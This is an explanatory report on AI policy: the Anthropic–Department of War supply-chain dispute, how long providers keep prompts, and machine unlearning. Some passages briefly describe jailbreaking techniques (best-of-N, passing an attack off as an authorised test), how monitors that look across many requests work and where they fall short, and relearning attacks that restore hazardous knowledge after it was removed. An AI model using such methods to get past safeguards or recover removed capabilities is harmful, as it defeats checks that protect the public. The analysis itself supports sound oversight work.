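
Police forces at least leave a log, but Anthropic had neither a log nor a technical control when it limited what the US Department of Defense could do with Claude. The department, which the government now calls the Department of War, had used Claude since 2024, including versions built for national security work from March 2025. The contract terms allowed uses that Anthropic's commercial policy forbade, including offensive cyber operations, but always excluded lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

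According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, this limit existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could not enforce it by technical means or see the department's prompts. The military version had a safeguard that scored prompts for risk, but it could not intervene, and Anthropic had no access to the scores. Anthropic would therefore have learned of a breach only from the department, a contractor or the press.

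In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two exclusions. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to conduct lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to obey the law would protect people too little. He offered to help the department move to another supplier.

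The department held that a private company should have no veto over lawful military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic had expected the department to call for permission if it needed an exception during an operation. He also pointed to an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in an operation abroad. Amodei told the department that Anthropic did not object to that use, but Michael wrote that the episode raised concern that the software might stop working.

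On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Anthropic three days to accept the clause. He threatened to declare the company a supply chain risk or to use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide its services. The threats were inconsistent, since using the Act would imply that the company was essential to national security. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two statutes, so two courts had to review the decision.

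Judge Rita Lin in California considered the older law, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. She suspended the measures in March and, on 27 August 2026, ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, had given it no hearing beforehand, and had not explained what less intrusive measures it had considered. She also rejected the technical case, because Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the department has installed it, and the department and its cloud providers test each new model before approving it. Her ruling left the department free to choose another supplier.

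The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, considered the other statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and upheld the exclusion by two votes to one on 25 September. Its decision in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) depended on that law's wider definition, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product to deny its function. Judge Gregory Katsas, for the majority, held that the definition does not require a bad motive. He noted that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude and that these had more than once stopped the model from performing tasks for government users.

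The judges' conclusions differ more than their views of the technology. Lin was describing a model that the department already has, which stays as it is. Katsas was also concerned with the next one. *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) quotes him as writing that the department cannot use AI systems "that remain trapped in amber". Anthropic shapes each new version through training, but testing before installation would seem to answer much of this concern. The majority still accepted that Hegseth could break with Anthropic completely instead of examining every use of Claude by every main contractor.

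The two courts drew opposite conclusions about free speech from the same history. Lin stressed that the restrictions had been in place for two years without complaint, and that the government punished Anthropic only once the argument became public. Katsas replied, in the extract in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without suffering for it, and that the department acted only when the negotiations failed. Lin's reading fits better with the memorandum in which the department complained of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press", while Katsas's fits better with the deadline, which concerned a contract term.

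Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, would have confined the 2018 law to deliberate subversion by deceptive means. She warned that the majority treats a contractor as a security risk if it is willing and able to enforce restrictions the department considers unreasonable. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, makes a similar criticism in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). If Henderson is right about the effect, the ruling reverses the usual advice on enforcement, because a limit built into the product is legally riskier for a supplier to the US military than one stated only in writing.

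Both rulings can stand because they concern different statutes, and ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reported that Lin's remained in effect. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the majority gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). A bipartisan group of 17 former officials backed the request (Vincent, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November. On 20 November, Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because the court had overturned panels that sided with the government in three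 major cases since 2018.

A rehearing may come too late to restore the working relationship. In September the department was already preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Anthropic kept its two exclusions in the contract, but they do not bind the suppliers that replace it.

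## How long prompts and logs are kept

A provider may store prompts to detect misuse spread over many requests, as in the 2025 espionage campaign. It may also want them for training, a court may demand them as evidence, and EU law will soon require logs from high-risk systems. Data protection law and customers who handle medical, legal or financial secrets give providers reasons to limit storage.

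### A maximum without a number, a minimum of six months

Article 13 of the GDPR requires a controller to tell people how long it will keep their data, or at least the criteria for setting that period. Under the storage limitation principle in Article 5(1)(e), the maximum period depends on the purpose, so a company that adds a purpose can also argue for a longer period. Thirty days may be enough to detect abuse, but a company that also trains models on chats can argue for keeping them for years.

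Regulators can act most easily against a company that has set no retention period. In November 2022 the CNIL fined the chat service Discord €800,000, partly because it had no retention policy and still held more than two million French accounts that nobody had used for over three years. It would be much harder for a regulator to prove that a company should delete prompts after 20 days instead of 30.

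The AI Act sets a minimum period for keeping the logs of high-risk systems. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's intended purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26(6) places the same duty on deployers. Other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, can override both retention duties. Like the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems, these do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

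The maximum and the minimum conflict less than they seem to, because a log need not contain the full text of a prompt. The Act requires logs to help people trace risks and monitor the system, but it lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition at a distance. Those logs must include the input data that led to a match. If a hospital's scribe counted as high-risk, the hospital could log the time of each session, the user, the software version and any errors, and delete the transcript. But if the scribe left an allergy out of a summary, an investigator would need the transcript to find out why, so a deployer has to decide in advance which records it would need to explain a mistake.

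Six months is also longer than model suppliers normally store business prompts. An employer that ranks job applicants with a model on a supplier's servers will have to keep its own logs, since the supplier may delete its copies after 30 days.

### A transcript on a supplier's servers

The hospital in the earlier example deletes a recording and transcript once the clinician has signed off the summary. But if the scribe's supplier uses an OpenAI model, there may be further copies that the hospital cannot see. The supplier would access the model through OpenAI's application programming interface (API), which lets one company's software send requests to another's. OpenAI's data guide for developers gives a separate retention period for each API function.

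The scribe first sends the recording to a transcription function, for which OpenAI stores nothing by default. It then sends the transcript to a language model to summarise. The model converts the text into arrays of numbers, which OpenAI may keep encrypted on the same machine for up to 24 hours. Keeping them saves computation if a later request begins with the same text.

A second copy goes into OpenAI's abuse-monitoring logs, which can include the transcript, the summary and the scores safety classifiers gave them. OpenAI keeps these logs for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or OpenAI reasonably needs them to protect its services or other people from harm.

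There may be a third copy, depending on how the supplier's programmers built the scribe. One common function, Responses, stores its results for at least 30 days unless the programmer switches storage off. Another, Conversations, stores the exchange until somebody deletes it. A programmer who uses Conversations could therefore leave a patient's words on OpenAI's servers indefinitely, although the hospital promises in its policy to delete them within hours. If the scribe passes text to another company's tool, that company's retention rules also apply.

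Backups complicate deletion further, because a company often cannot remove one record from a backup without rewriting the whole file. The ICO accepts some delay if the company puts the data "beyond use", meaning it does nothing with the copy until it is overwritten on the normal schedule. A company can also encrypt each customer's data under a separate key, then destroy that key to make every copy unreadable at once.

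OpenAI has not trained models on API data since March 2023 unless the customer opts in. If a customer does opt in, deleting a transcript would not change a model already trained on it. Ordinarily, the last copy disappears once the 30-day logs expire and any backups have been overwritten. A legal hold, a duty to preserve possible evidence for a lawsuit, suspends deletion for as long as the court or the parties need the data.

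The supplier can avoid most of these copies by applying for zero data retention, which means the provider does not store prompts and outputs after answering. OpenAI then leaves customer content out of the abuse logs and overrides any instruction to store a response. But functions that depend on storage, such as Conversations, still store text. OpenAI also scans uploaded images for child sexual abuse material and keeps suspected cases for manual review, whatever the customer's settings.

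Anthropic's version of zero retention has similar exceptions. Anthropic keeps files that a customer uploads for repeated use until the customer deletes them, caches some data for up to 24 hours, and keeps the results of its safety classifiers. For Claude Code, its programming tool, it reserves the right to store prompts where needed to comply with the law or combat misuse. Before a hospital repeats the supplier's "zero retention" promise to patients, it should ask which functions the scribe uses.

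### Periods for consumers and businesses

How long the two companies keep prompts and logs depends more on the type of account than on how sensitive the text is. The table compares their main arrangements, using the consumer periods from the terms they published in 2025.

| Customer | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | Up to five years if the user allows training; otherwise until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days |
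| Business using the API, most capable models | Up to 30 days in abuse logs; longer for some functions | At least 30 days, then automatic deletion |
| Business with zero retention | No customer content after the answer, with exceptions | The same for older models; for the most capable ones, only under special arrangements |

Anthropic's five-year period, which it introduced in autumn 2025, shows how a new purpose can lengthen retention. Until then, it had not trained on consumer chats by default and had deleted most of them within 30 days of a user's request. Its privacy pages also allowed it to keep chats that broke its usage policy for up to two years, and the safety scores for up to seven. Users could easily miss another exception in Google's 2025 notice for its Gemini app, under which Google kept human-reviewed chats for up to three years, even if the user had deleted them.

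Businesses have more control, though often only after the provider approves them. According to OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance*, qualifying organisations can configure how long OpenAI keeps their data. Companies that reach a model through a cloud service have to check that service's settings too. Amazon Bedrock, through which AWS offers models from several companies, lets customers turn off storage of a response, but with some models AWS may still keep the data for safety review, and the customer cannot retrieve them. A customer that needs guaranteed zero retention must select a separate mode.

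### The dispute over 30 days

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released its most capable models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, with a rule that it would store all their prompts and outputs for 30 days. Both used the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 was available only to approved partners, while Fable 5 was on general sale with extra safeguards, particularly for cybersecurity and biology. The rule applied on every platform that offered the models, including to businesses that had zero retention with earlier models. Consumers saw no change, because Anthropic already stored their chats.

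Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* justifies the retention rule by citing attacks that cannot be detected from a single request. In one of them, best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping one will get through. Espionage and extortion campaigns can also be undetectable from a single request. By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored text. If an automated system flags it, a small group of approved reviewers can read it, and a log they cannot alter records each access. Anthropic deletes the text after 30 days unless a system has flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

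Anthropic expected the rule to be unpopular. It wrote in an August risk report that the rule could "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not follow, as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*.

Many businesses objected to the retention requirement. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reports that banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt the models, and that Microsoft restricted their use inside the company. Willing's claim that storing such data violates the GDPR is too sweeping, because the GDPR allows a company to store personal data for security if it has a legal ground and can justify how long it keeps the data.

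Contracts and professional rules were probably the greater obstacles. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that a business that lets another company hold its data has to notify its own customers and update its contracts. Strict rules also govern who may read privileged legal documents or drug-safety reports. A shorter retention period would not have solved the problem of who may read them, because a single reading by an outsider could breach the rules.

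OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed an alternative on 19 August. The system, Private Safety Processing, would look for patterns across requests without letting OpenAI staff read them. OpenAI agreed with Anthropic that some risks appear only over several interactions, but rejected the conclusion that the provider has to hold readable text. It was then testing the system with early customers and planned to start rolling it out in September.

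Anthropic announced its own alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on 1 September, alongside Fable 5.1. It said it had designed the system with more than 100 customers, including a group of security chiefs at the largest American banks. That work must have started well before OpenAI's preview, so the competition probably affected the timing more than the design. Until the system was ready, Anthropic offered eligible customers zero retention on Fable 5 and 5.1. The public beta followed in late November. On 23 November, Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* that business customers could now keep prompts and responses on their own servers.

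The two companies' policies are more alike than they appeared in August, because OpenAI's promise of zero retention is also conditional. OpenAI's terms allow it to withdraw zero retention from a particular customer for a particular model after written notice. It can then store the customer's text in encrypted form, with no human review unless the law requires it. If it reasonably needs to investigate or prevent severe risks, it can instead keep the text that its classifiers flag and have people read it. Unlike Anthropic, which applied its retention rule to every business by default, OpenAI has reserved the power to impose one on selected customers.

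### Detecting patterns in data the customer holds

Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave Axios an example of what both systems are meant to catch. In one conversation, a user asks about a weakness in a company's software. In another, the same user asks about remote access or which security tools could detect it. Each question could come from a student or a system administrator, but together they may point to a planned attack.

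In both designs, the usual classifiers still check each request as it arrives. The request and the answer then go into cloud storage that the customer controls, encrypted with the customer's keys. The provider's automated system reads recent traffic from that storage and looks for patterns across requests. The patterns Anthropic's system looks for include attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and signs that someone has stolen a customer's login details. If the system finds a suspicious pattern, it sends an alert.

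The companies differ in who receives the alert. OpenAI gets the category and severity of the suspected activity, which it can use to decide whether to act against the account. The customer gets the full alert, investigates it in its own records and may share text with OpenAI if it wants to appeal. Anthropic sends its alerts, called "Safety Cases", to the customer. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes them as files that contain no prompts or responses and that a security team can load into its existing monitoring software. On Amazon Bedrock and Google's cloud, the cloud company runs the safeguards and the data stay in that company's environment.

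OpenAI also offers a version of Private Safety Processing in which OpenAI stores the text, encrypted with keys that the customer controls and OpenAI's staff do not have. Because the customer no longer has physical custody of the data, the protection depends more on how OpenAI manages access to those keys.

In both designs, the provider's software has to decrypt the text to analyse it. Customers therefore rely on access controls and on the provider's assurance that its staff cannot decrypt the text in the same way. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), considers the architecture entirely feasible but difficult to verify. He also points out that a system can detect behaviour over time only if it retains some earlier information. Here, "zero retention" means that the provider keeps no copy, but the customer has to keep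 one.

An alert can also reveal information by itself. If OpenAI receives a high-severity cyber alert about a law firm, it might reasonably guess that the firm is handling a hacking case. The provider also knows which account sent requests and when. Willing therefore advises buyers to ask what happens to metadata and safety signals as well as prompts.

Removing the provider's human reviewers also has a drawback. A reviewer with the text might be able to tell an authorised security test from an attack, although the espionage group fooled Claude by presenting its attack as an authorised test. OpenAI now has to make this judgement from a category and a severity score, unless the customer chooses to share more. Under Anthropic's design, the customer makes the judgement, and Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that a regulated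 firm must now find staff to handle the alerts.

This arrangement should work well when the customer is the victim. A bank, for example, has good reason to investigate if a thief is using its account or an AI agent has broken into one of its databases. The arrangement is weaker when the customer is the attacker, who can ignore an alert and controls the evidence. Both companies reduce this risk by restricting zero retention to customers they have approved, and Anthropic still applies its real-time classifiers and enforcement systems to all traffic. A campaign spread over several customers may also be harder to piece together when the provider no longer holds all the text in one place.

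### Which Anthropic rule applies now

As of early December 2026, the 30-day rule is still the default for Anthropic's most capable models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six: Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2, and Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2. Older Claude models remain under the customer's existing terms.

Customers can avoid the default in two ways. Businesses that qualify can use Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, now in public beta, and hold the monitoring data themselves. Eligible customers can also have ordinary zero retention temporarily while they move to the new system. This second option covers only the three Fable models and generally only the customer's internal business applications. Anthropic or the cloud provider contacts eligible organisations, but organisations can also apply. Anthropic may withdraw the option at any time.

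Willing's headline that Anthropic dropped the requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1 goes too far, because Anthropic kept the requirement as the default and the temporary exception does not include Mythos. Bonifacic's "softens" is more accurate. Anthropic's help page is also confusing because it first rules out zero retention wherever the listed models are available, then offers it to eligible customers. The second statement is an exception to the first. A hospital whose scribe runs on Fable should assume that Anthropic stores its transcripts for 30 days unless the supplier can show an agreement that says otherwise.

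Protection varies even among customers of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, because storage in the customer's cloud, the customer's own encryption keys and fully automated review are separate options, and the customer has to switch on each one. Anthropic charges nothing for them, but the cloud company bills the customer for storage. According to The Stack, customers hold the data under their own retention policies, so they also decide how long to keep prompts and must justify that decision under the GDPR.

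### The ChatGPT preservation order

A court can override a provider's promise to delete data. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for training its models on the newspaper's articles without permission. The newspaper wanted ChatGPT's stored answers as evidence, partly to find out whether people had used the chatbot to get around its paywall, and argued that OpenAI was deleting them.

On 13 May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, in the federal court in Manhattan, ordered OpenAI to preserve and set apart all output logs that it would otherwise delete. Maatman, Donoho and Ryan note in *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* that the order covered chats that users had asked OpenAI to delete and data that privacy laws required it to erase. OpenAI asked the judge to reconsider, but she refused within days, holding that it was too early to decide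 whether the burden was proportionate. In June she denied a ChatGPT user's request to join the case to protect his deleted chats.

The order covered consumer accounts and ordinary API customers. OpenAI said it did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise or API customers with zero retention. OpenAI had nothing to preserve for the zero-retention customers. This is the strongest practical argument for zero retention, because a court can order a company to keep data it already has, regardless of contracts or privacy settings. If customers store the text themselves, as in the 2026 designs, a litigant can still ask a court to order them to produce it.

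European users were in a particularly awkward position. Under Article 48 of the GDPR, a non-EU court's order to transfer or disclose personal data is enforceable only if it is based on an international agreement, such as a legal assistance treaty. The GDPR's right to erasure has an exception for legal claims, but it is debatable whether that covers the chats of millions of people unconnected to the case.

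The parties eventually negotiated a narrower arrangement, which Judge Wang approved on 9 October 2025. It ended OpenAI's general duty to preserve new logs as of 26 September and excluded requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. OpenAI had to keep the logs it had already set aside. Willison (2025) points out in *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data* that it also had to keep data from accounts the Times had flagged. For more than four months, then, most ChatGPT users could not remove their chats from OpenAI's storage by deleting them, and some of the chats they had tried to delete remained there after the duty ended.

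The next dispute was over which chats OpenAI had to disclose. The Times first asked for 120 million, and OpenAI offered a sample of 20 million. When the Times asked for the whole sample, OpenAI objected that 99.99% of the chats had nothing to do with the case. In early December 2025 Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over all 20 million within seven days of removing identifying details. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI ordered to turn over 20 million ChatGPT chats* (2025), she found them relevant both to the copyright claim and to OpenAI's own allegation that the Times had manipulated evidence. She thought that removing identifying details, together with the court's other protections, was enough to protect users' privacy. OpenAI appealed, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026.

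OpenAI said the sample came from consumer chats between December 2022 and November 2024, before the preservation order existed. Most of these users were exposed because OpenAI normally keeps chats until the user deletes them, not because of the order. Removing names and account numbers does not fully protect people, since a long conversation about someone's job, illness or family can still identify them.

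The dispute over deletion continued in July 2026, when the Times and other news organisations asked the court to sanction OpenAI, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. They accused it of deleting ChatGPT logs and of concealing for two years that it had tools to search its training data and outputs for their articles. As of 2 November, the publishers were still waiting for a summary judgment ruling (a decision without a trial) on the main question of copyright, according to Rijo (2026), *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*.

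## Removing data from a trained model

A company can delete a patient's recording from every server and backup without changing a model it has already trained on that recording. Training adjusts a model's parameters in many small steps. At each step, the software takes a batch of records, calculates how the parameters would have to change to reduce the model's error on each record, and moves them slightly in the average direction. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues point out in *Machine Unlearning* (2019) that each step builds on the ones before it. One patient's recording therefore slightly affects a great many parameters, and nobody can pick out its contribution to each.

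### Memorisation

A model has memorised a record when training has encoded that particular record in its parameters. Researchers usually measure this by extraction. In the standard test, they take 100 tokens (words or parts of words) from a known training text, give the model the first 50 and check whether it produces the other 50 exactly.

In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to recover whole books from four commercial models in August and September 2025. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced 76.8% of the first Harry Potter novel almost word for word, and xAI's Grok 3 reproduced 70.3%, although the researchers did not try to bypass their safeguards. After the researchers bypassed the other two models' safeguards, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced 95.8% and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 only 4%. The settings differed, so the percentages cannot be used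 to rank the models. Most attempts on the study's eleven copyrighted books recovered 10% of the text or less.

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) found similar variation among downloadable models. Llama 3.1 70B appeared to have memorised a few entire books, while most models had memorised little of many other books. Models probably memorise famous novels the most, because the training data contains many copies and quotations of them. A hospital letter normally appears only once, so a model is less likely to memorise it, but the patient has more to lose if it does.

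Extraction matters for data protection because the EDPB's test for an anonymous model depends on it. It also matters for copyright, because a German court ruled against OpenAI, holding that text memorised in a model can itself be an infringing copy. That ruling was under appeal when Ahmed and colleagues wrote.

A record can also influence a model that cannot reproduce it. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, imagine a company that trains a model on worked maths solutions it had no right to use. The model might be unable to repeat any of the solutions and still be better at maths because of them. Removing the effect of the data would mean removing that improvement, unless the model would have gained it from the remaining data.

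### Exact and approximate unlearning

Unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if the developer had never trained it on certain data, called the forget set. The obvious way to do this is to delete the forget set and train a new model from scratch on the remaining data. Any faster method has to give an equivalent result, and researchers define "equivalent" in two ways.

Exact unlearning requires that the resulting model has the same probability distribution as a model retrained without the data. The definition refers to a distribution because training software shuffles the records and usually starts from random parameters, so two runs on identical data produce different models. An exact method has to produce each possible model as often as retraining would, but it doesn't have to reproduce a particular retrained model.

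Approximate unlearning allows a small difference, which two numbers, ε (epsilon) and δ (delta), limit. Let U be the model after unlearning and R the model retrained without the forget set. For every set S of possible models, both of these must hold:

Pr[U ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[R ∈ S] + δ

Pr[R ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[U ∈ S] + δ

Epsilon limits the ratio between the two probabilities. If ε is 0.1, no outcome can be more than about 11% likelier under one procedure than under the other, so an observer who examines the model learns very little about whether the developer ever used the data. If ε is 1, the ratio can reach 2.7. If ε is 10, it can reach about 22,000, and the guarantee is practically worthless. Delta is the most by which the probability of any outcome can exceed that limit. A δ of 0.00001 allows an excess of one in 100,000, which leaves room for a rare failure in which the removed record is plainly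 recognisable. When both numbers are zero, the definition becomes exact unlearning.

The formula comes from differential privacy, a way of training that limits how much any single record can affect the result. *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (2019), which introduced this version of unlearning, observes that a developer does not need to remove data that the model never memorised. Differential privacy would therefore be enough, though it often makes the model much less accurate. Bourtoule and colleagues disagree because they read the right to erasure as requiring no effect at all, and the limit on each record's effect is never zero. Their reading is stricter than the GDPR clearly requires, since the regulation requires reasonable steps from controllers in at least some cases, but its advantage is that nobody has to decide how much influence is acceptable.

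### Sharded training

Bourtoule and colleagues designed a method of exact unlearning that avoids retraining on all the data. They call it SISA, for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training, and the developer has to adopt it before training starts:

1. The developer divides the training data into separate parts, called shards, and puts each record in only one of them.
2. It trains a separate model on each shard. The models exchange nothing during training, so a record can affect only one of them.
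3. Within each shard, it adds the data in slices. It trains on the first slice and saves the parameters, then trains on the first two slices and saves them again, and so on.
4. To answer a query, it runs all the models and combines their answers, for example by majority vote.
5. When someone asks for a record to be deleted, the developer finds the shard and slice that contain it, deletes it, goes back to the parameters saved just before that slice, and retrains that one model from there.

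With 20 equal shards, deleting one record means retraining on about 5% of the data. Slicing reduces this to about 3.4% on average with 50 slices per shard. The saving shrinks quickly as requests accumulate, because each request may affect a different shard. The table excludes slicing and assumes the developer handles all the requests together.

| Records to delete | Where they are | Share of data to retrain on |
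|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any shard | 5% |
| 20 | All in the same shard | 5% |
| 20 | Placed at random | About 64% on average |
| 20 | One in each shard | 100% |
| 60 | Placed at random | About 95% on average |

Each of the 20 records has a 19/20 chance of being outside a given shard, so the chance that all 20 are outside it is (19/20)^20, or about 36%. On average, the other 64% of shards must be retrained. If the developer instead retrained after each of the 20 requests, the total work would be about the same as retraining on everything once.

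A developer that can predict which records people will withdraw can group those records so that withdrawals affect fewer models. For example, a scribe supplier that trained on recordings from several hospitals could give each hospital its own shard, so that one hospital's withdrawal would affect only one model. Bourtoule and colleagues warn that sorting people by how likely they are to withdraw may make the models less fair, since groups that a system treats badly have more reason to leave.

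Sharding also reduces accuracy, because each model learns from less data. With 20 shards of 50 slices each, Bourtoule and colleagues handled 8 deletions from a set of shopping records 4.63 times faster than by full retraining, and 18 deletions from a set of house-number images 2.45 times faster. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points in both cases. On ImageNet, a much harder set of photographs in 1,000 categories, 39 deletions were only 1.36 times faster, and accuracy (counting any correct answer in the model's top five) fell by 19.45 points. In another test, starting every shard from a model already trained on public data recovered most of the loss, but the guarantee then doesn't cover the public data. The loss of accuracy makes SISA a poor fit for large language models, because much of their ability comes from training a single model on an enormous body of text.

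### Editing a large language model

Developers of large language models try to remove data by editing the finished model. Gradient ascent runs ordinary training in reverse, changing the parameters so that the model is less likely to produce the unwanted text. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) disrupts the model's internal calculations when it processes the unwanted topic. Another approach trains the model to reply that it does not know. Developers usually combine such methods with training on other text to preserve the model's general ability. Some products only filter the prompt or the answer and leave the parameters unchanged.

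Yoon and colleagues argue that "unlearning" should refer only to methods that try to match a model retrained without a specified set of data. They would describe most of what now goes by that name as suppression, editing or refusal. This distinction would help a regulator, because a person who withdraws a record wants it removed, and a model that has only learned to refuse may still contain it.

The main benchmarks differ on this point too. *OpenUnlearning* (2025), a toolkit that combines three of them, gives their contents:

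| Benchmark | What the model should lose | Comparison with a retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| TOFU | Facts about some of 200 invented authors, with 20 questions and answers on each | Yes |
| MUSE | Books and news articles | For privacy leaks, but not for repeated text or facts |
| WMDP | Hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, tested by 3,668 multiple-choice questions | No |

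TOFU uses invented authors, whom a model cannot have learned about anywhere else, so a model retrained without the data about them is a reliable comparison. Its main score compares the edited and retrained models by the relative probability each assigns to correct and wrong answers. Some later studies used the same questions without the retrained model and counted any failure to answer as success. This scoring rewards refusal and can penalize a good method, since a model that never saw the data may still guess some answers correctly.

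Even a careful question-and-answer test can miss data that an AI agent reveals outside its answers. *K-Bench* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) placed invented personal details in an agent's model, prompt or searchable database, then looked for them in six places, including the agent's reasoning, its tool calls and the results the tools returned. In one case, a filter removed a date of birth from the agent's answer, but the result of its database search still showed it. When the details were in the prompt or the database, tests in the style of TOFU and MUSE reported no leak, but the agent revealed the details on 22% to 86% of queries. Editing the model does not remove data from the database, so the operator also has to delete the record there.

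The results were also poor when the details were in the model itself. Yu and colleagues tested 20 published methods that edit parameters, and none demonstrably removed the details. Most left them easy to obtain, broke the agent or failed to match a retrained model. One method based on refusal withstood every attempt to extract the details, but there was no evidence that it had removed them. The only intervention that made the agent forget selectively did so by corrupting the input, which leaves the parameters unchanged. The models tested had at most nine billion parameters, far fewer than the largest commercial models, and the best method differed from one model to the next. A developer therefore can't rely on a result for someone else's model.

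### Whether removed knowledge returns

If a method only hides knowledge, further training can bring it back. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, tested this on Llama-3.1-8B with the cybersecurity questions from WMDP. The original model answered 57.6% correctly. Unlearning with RMU reduced this to 28.7%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. After further training on related questions that were not in the final test, the score rose to 54.6%, which recovered about nine-tenths of the loss.

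Xiao and colleagues attribute the problem to which parts of the model's internal activity existing methods change. Most of the variation in this activity lies along a few dominant directions, which many different inputs share. Existing methods mainly change the model along these directions, and further training quickly reverses the change. They instead targeted the many minor directions, where reversal is slower. Their most resistant combination reduced the score to 25.9%, and further training raised it only to 31.6%. The combination also preserved general knowledge much better than RMU did. This is progress, but the test used a fixed amount of training, and someone with a copy of the model could train it for longer.

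Unlearned knowledge can also return by accident. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) made a model forget the names of some TOFU authors and then trained it on harmless text. Training on questions about the same authors in a different form restored few of the names, but training on questions about other authors, phrased like the forgotten ones, restored many more. This is probably because similar sentence structures change the parameters in similar ways. Rewording the forget set in many forms before unlearning reduced the effect.

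A customer that adapts the model to its own work could therefore undo a deletion without knowing there had been one. A developer that relies on editing would have to repeat its tests after every update, which it can't do for copies that other people have downloaded.

### Proving that data are gone

A test that extracts a record proves that the model still holds it, but a test that finds nothing may have been too weak. Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, measure how far an unlearning method falls short of the formal definition. The auditor trains a model on a random half of a pool of records, together with the rest of the data, and applies the unlearning method to that half. The auditor then guesses from the resulting model which records were in that half. If the unlearning were perfect, the guesses could be no better than chance. The more often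 the auditor guesses correctly over repeated runs, the higher ε must be.

On a small image classifier, gradient ascent and further training on the retained data both had an ε of at least about 80, far too high for any useful guarantee. One method with a mathematical proof had an ε of at least 142.5, but its proof assumed a convex error function (roughly, one with a single valley), which neural networks do not have. Two methods whose proofs do cover neural networks gave results near zero under their guarantees.

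The near-zero result is weaker evidence than it looks. One of the two methods still scored near zero when Sarmasarkar and colleagues set its target ε to 100,000, which provides no meaningful guarantee, so the audit was probably not sensitive enough to detect the data's remaining influence. Their audit can only refute a claim of unlearning, not confirm it. It also requires the auditor to repeat the training and unlearning many times, which is feasible for a small classifier but not for a large language model.

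*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) gives a more basic reason why nobody can prove unlearning from the parameters alone. Each training step depends only on the average effect of a batch, and a different batch can have almost the same average effect. Two different sets of data can therefore lead to the same model. If only one set contains a patient's record, nobody can tell from the parameters whether the company trained on that record.

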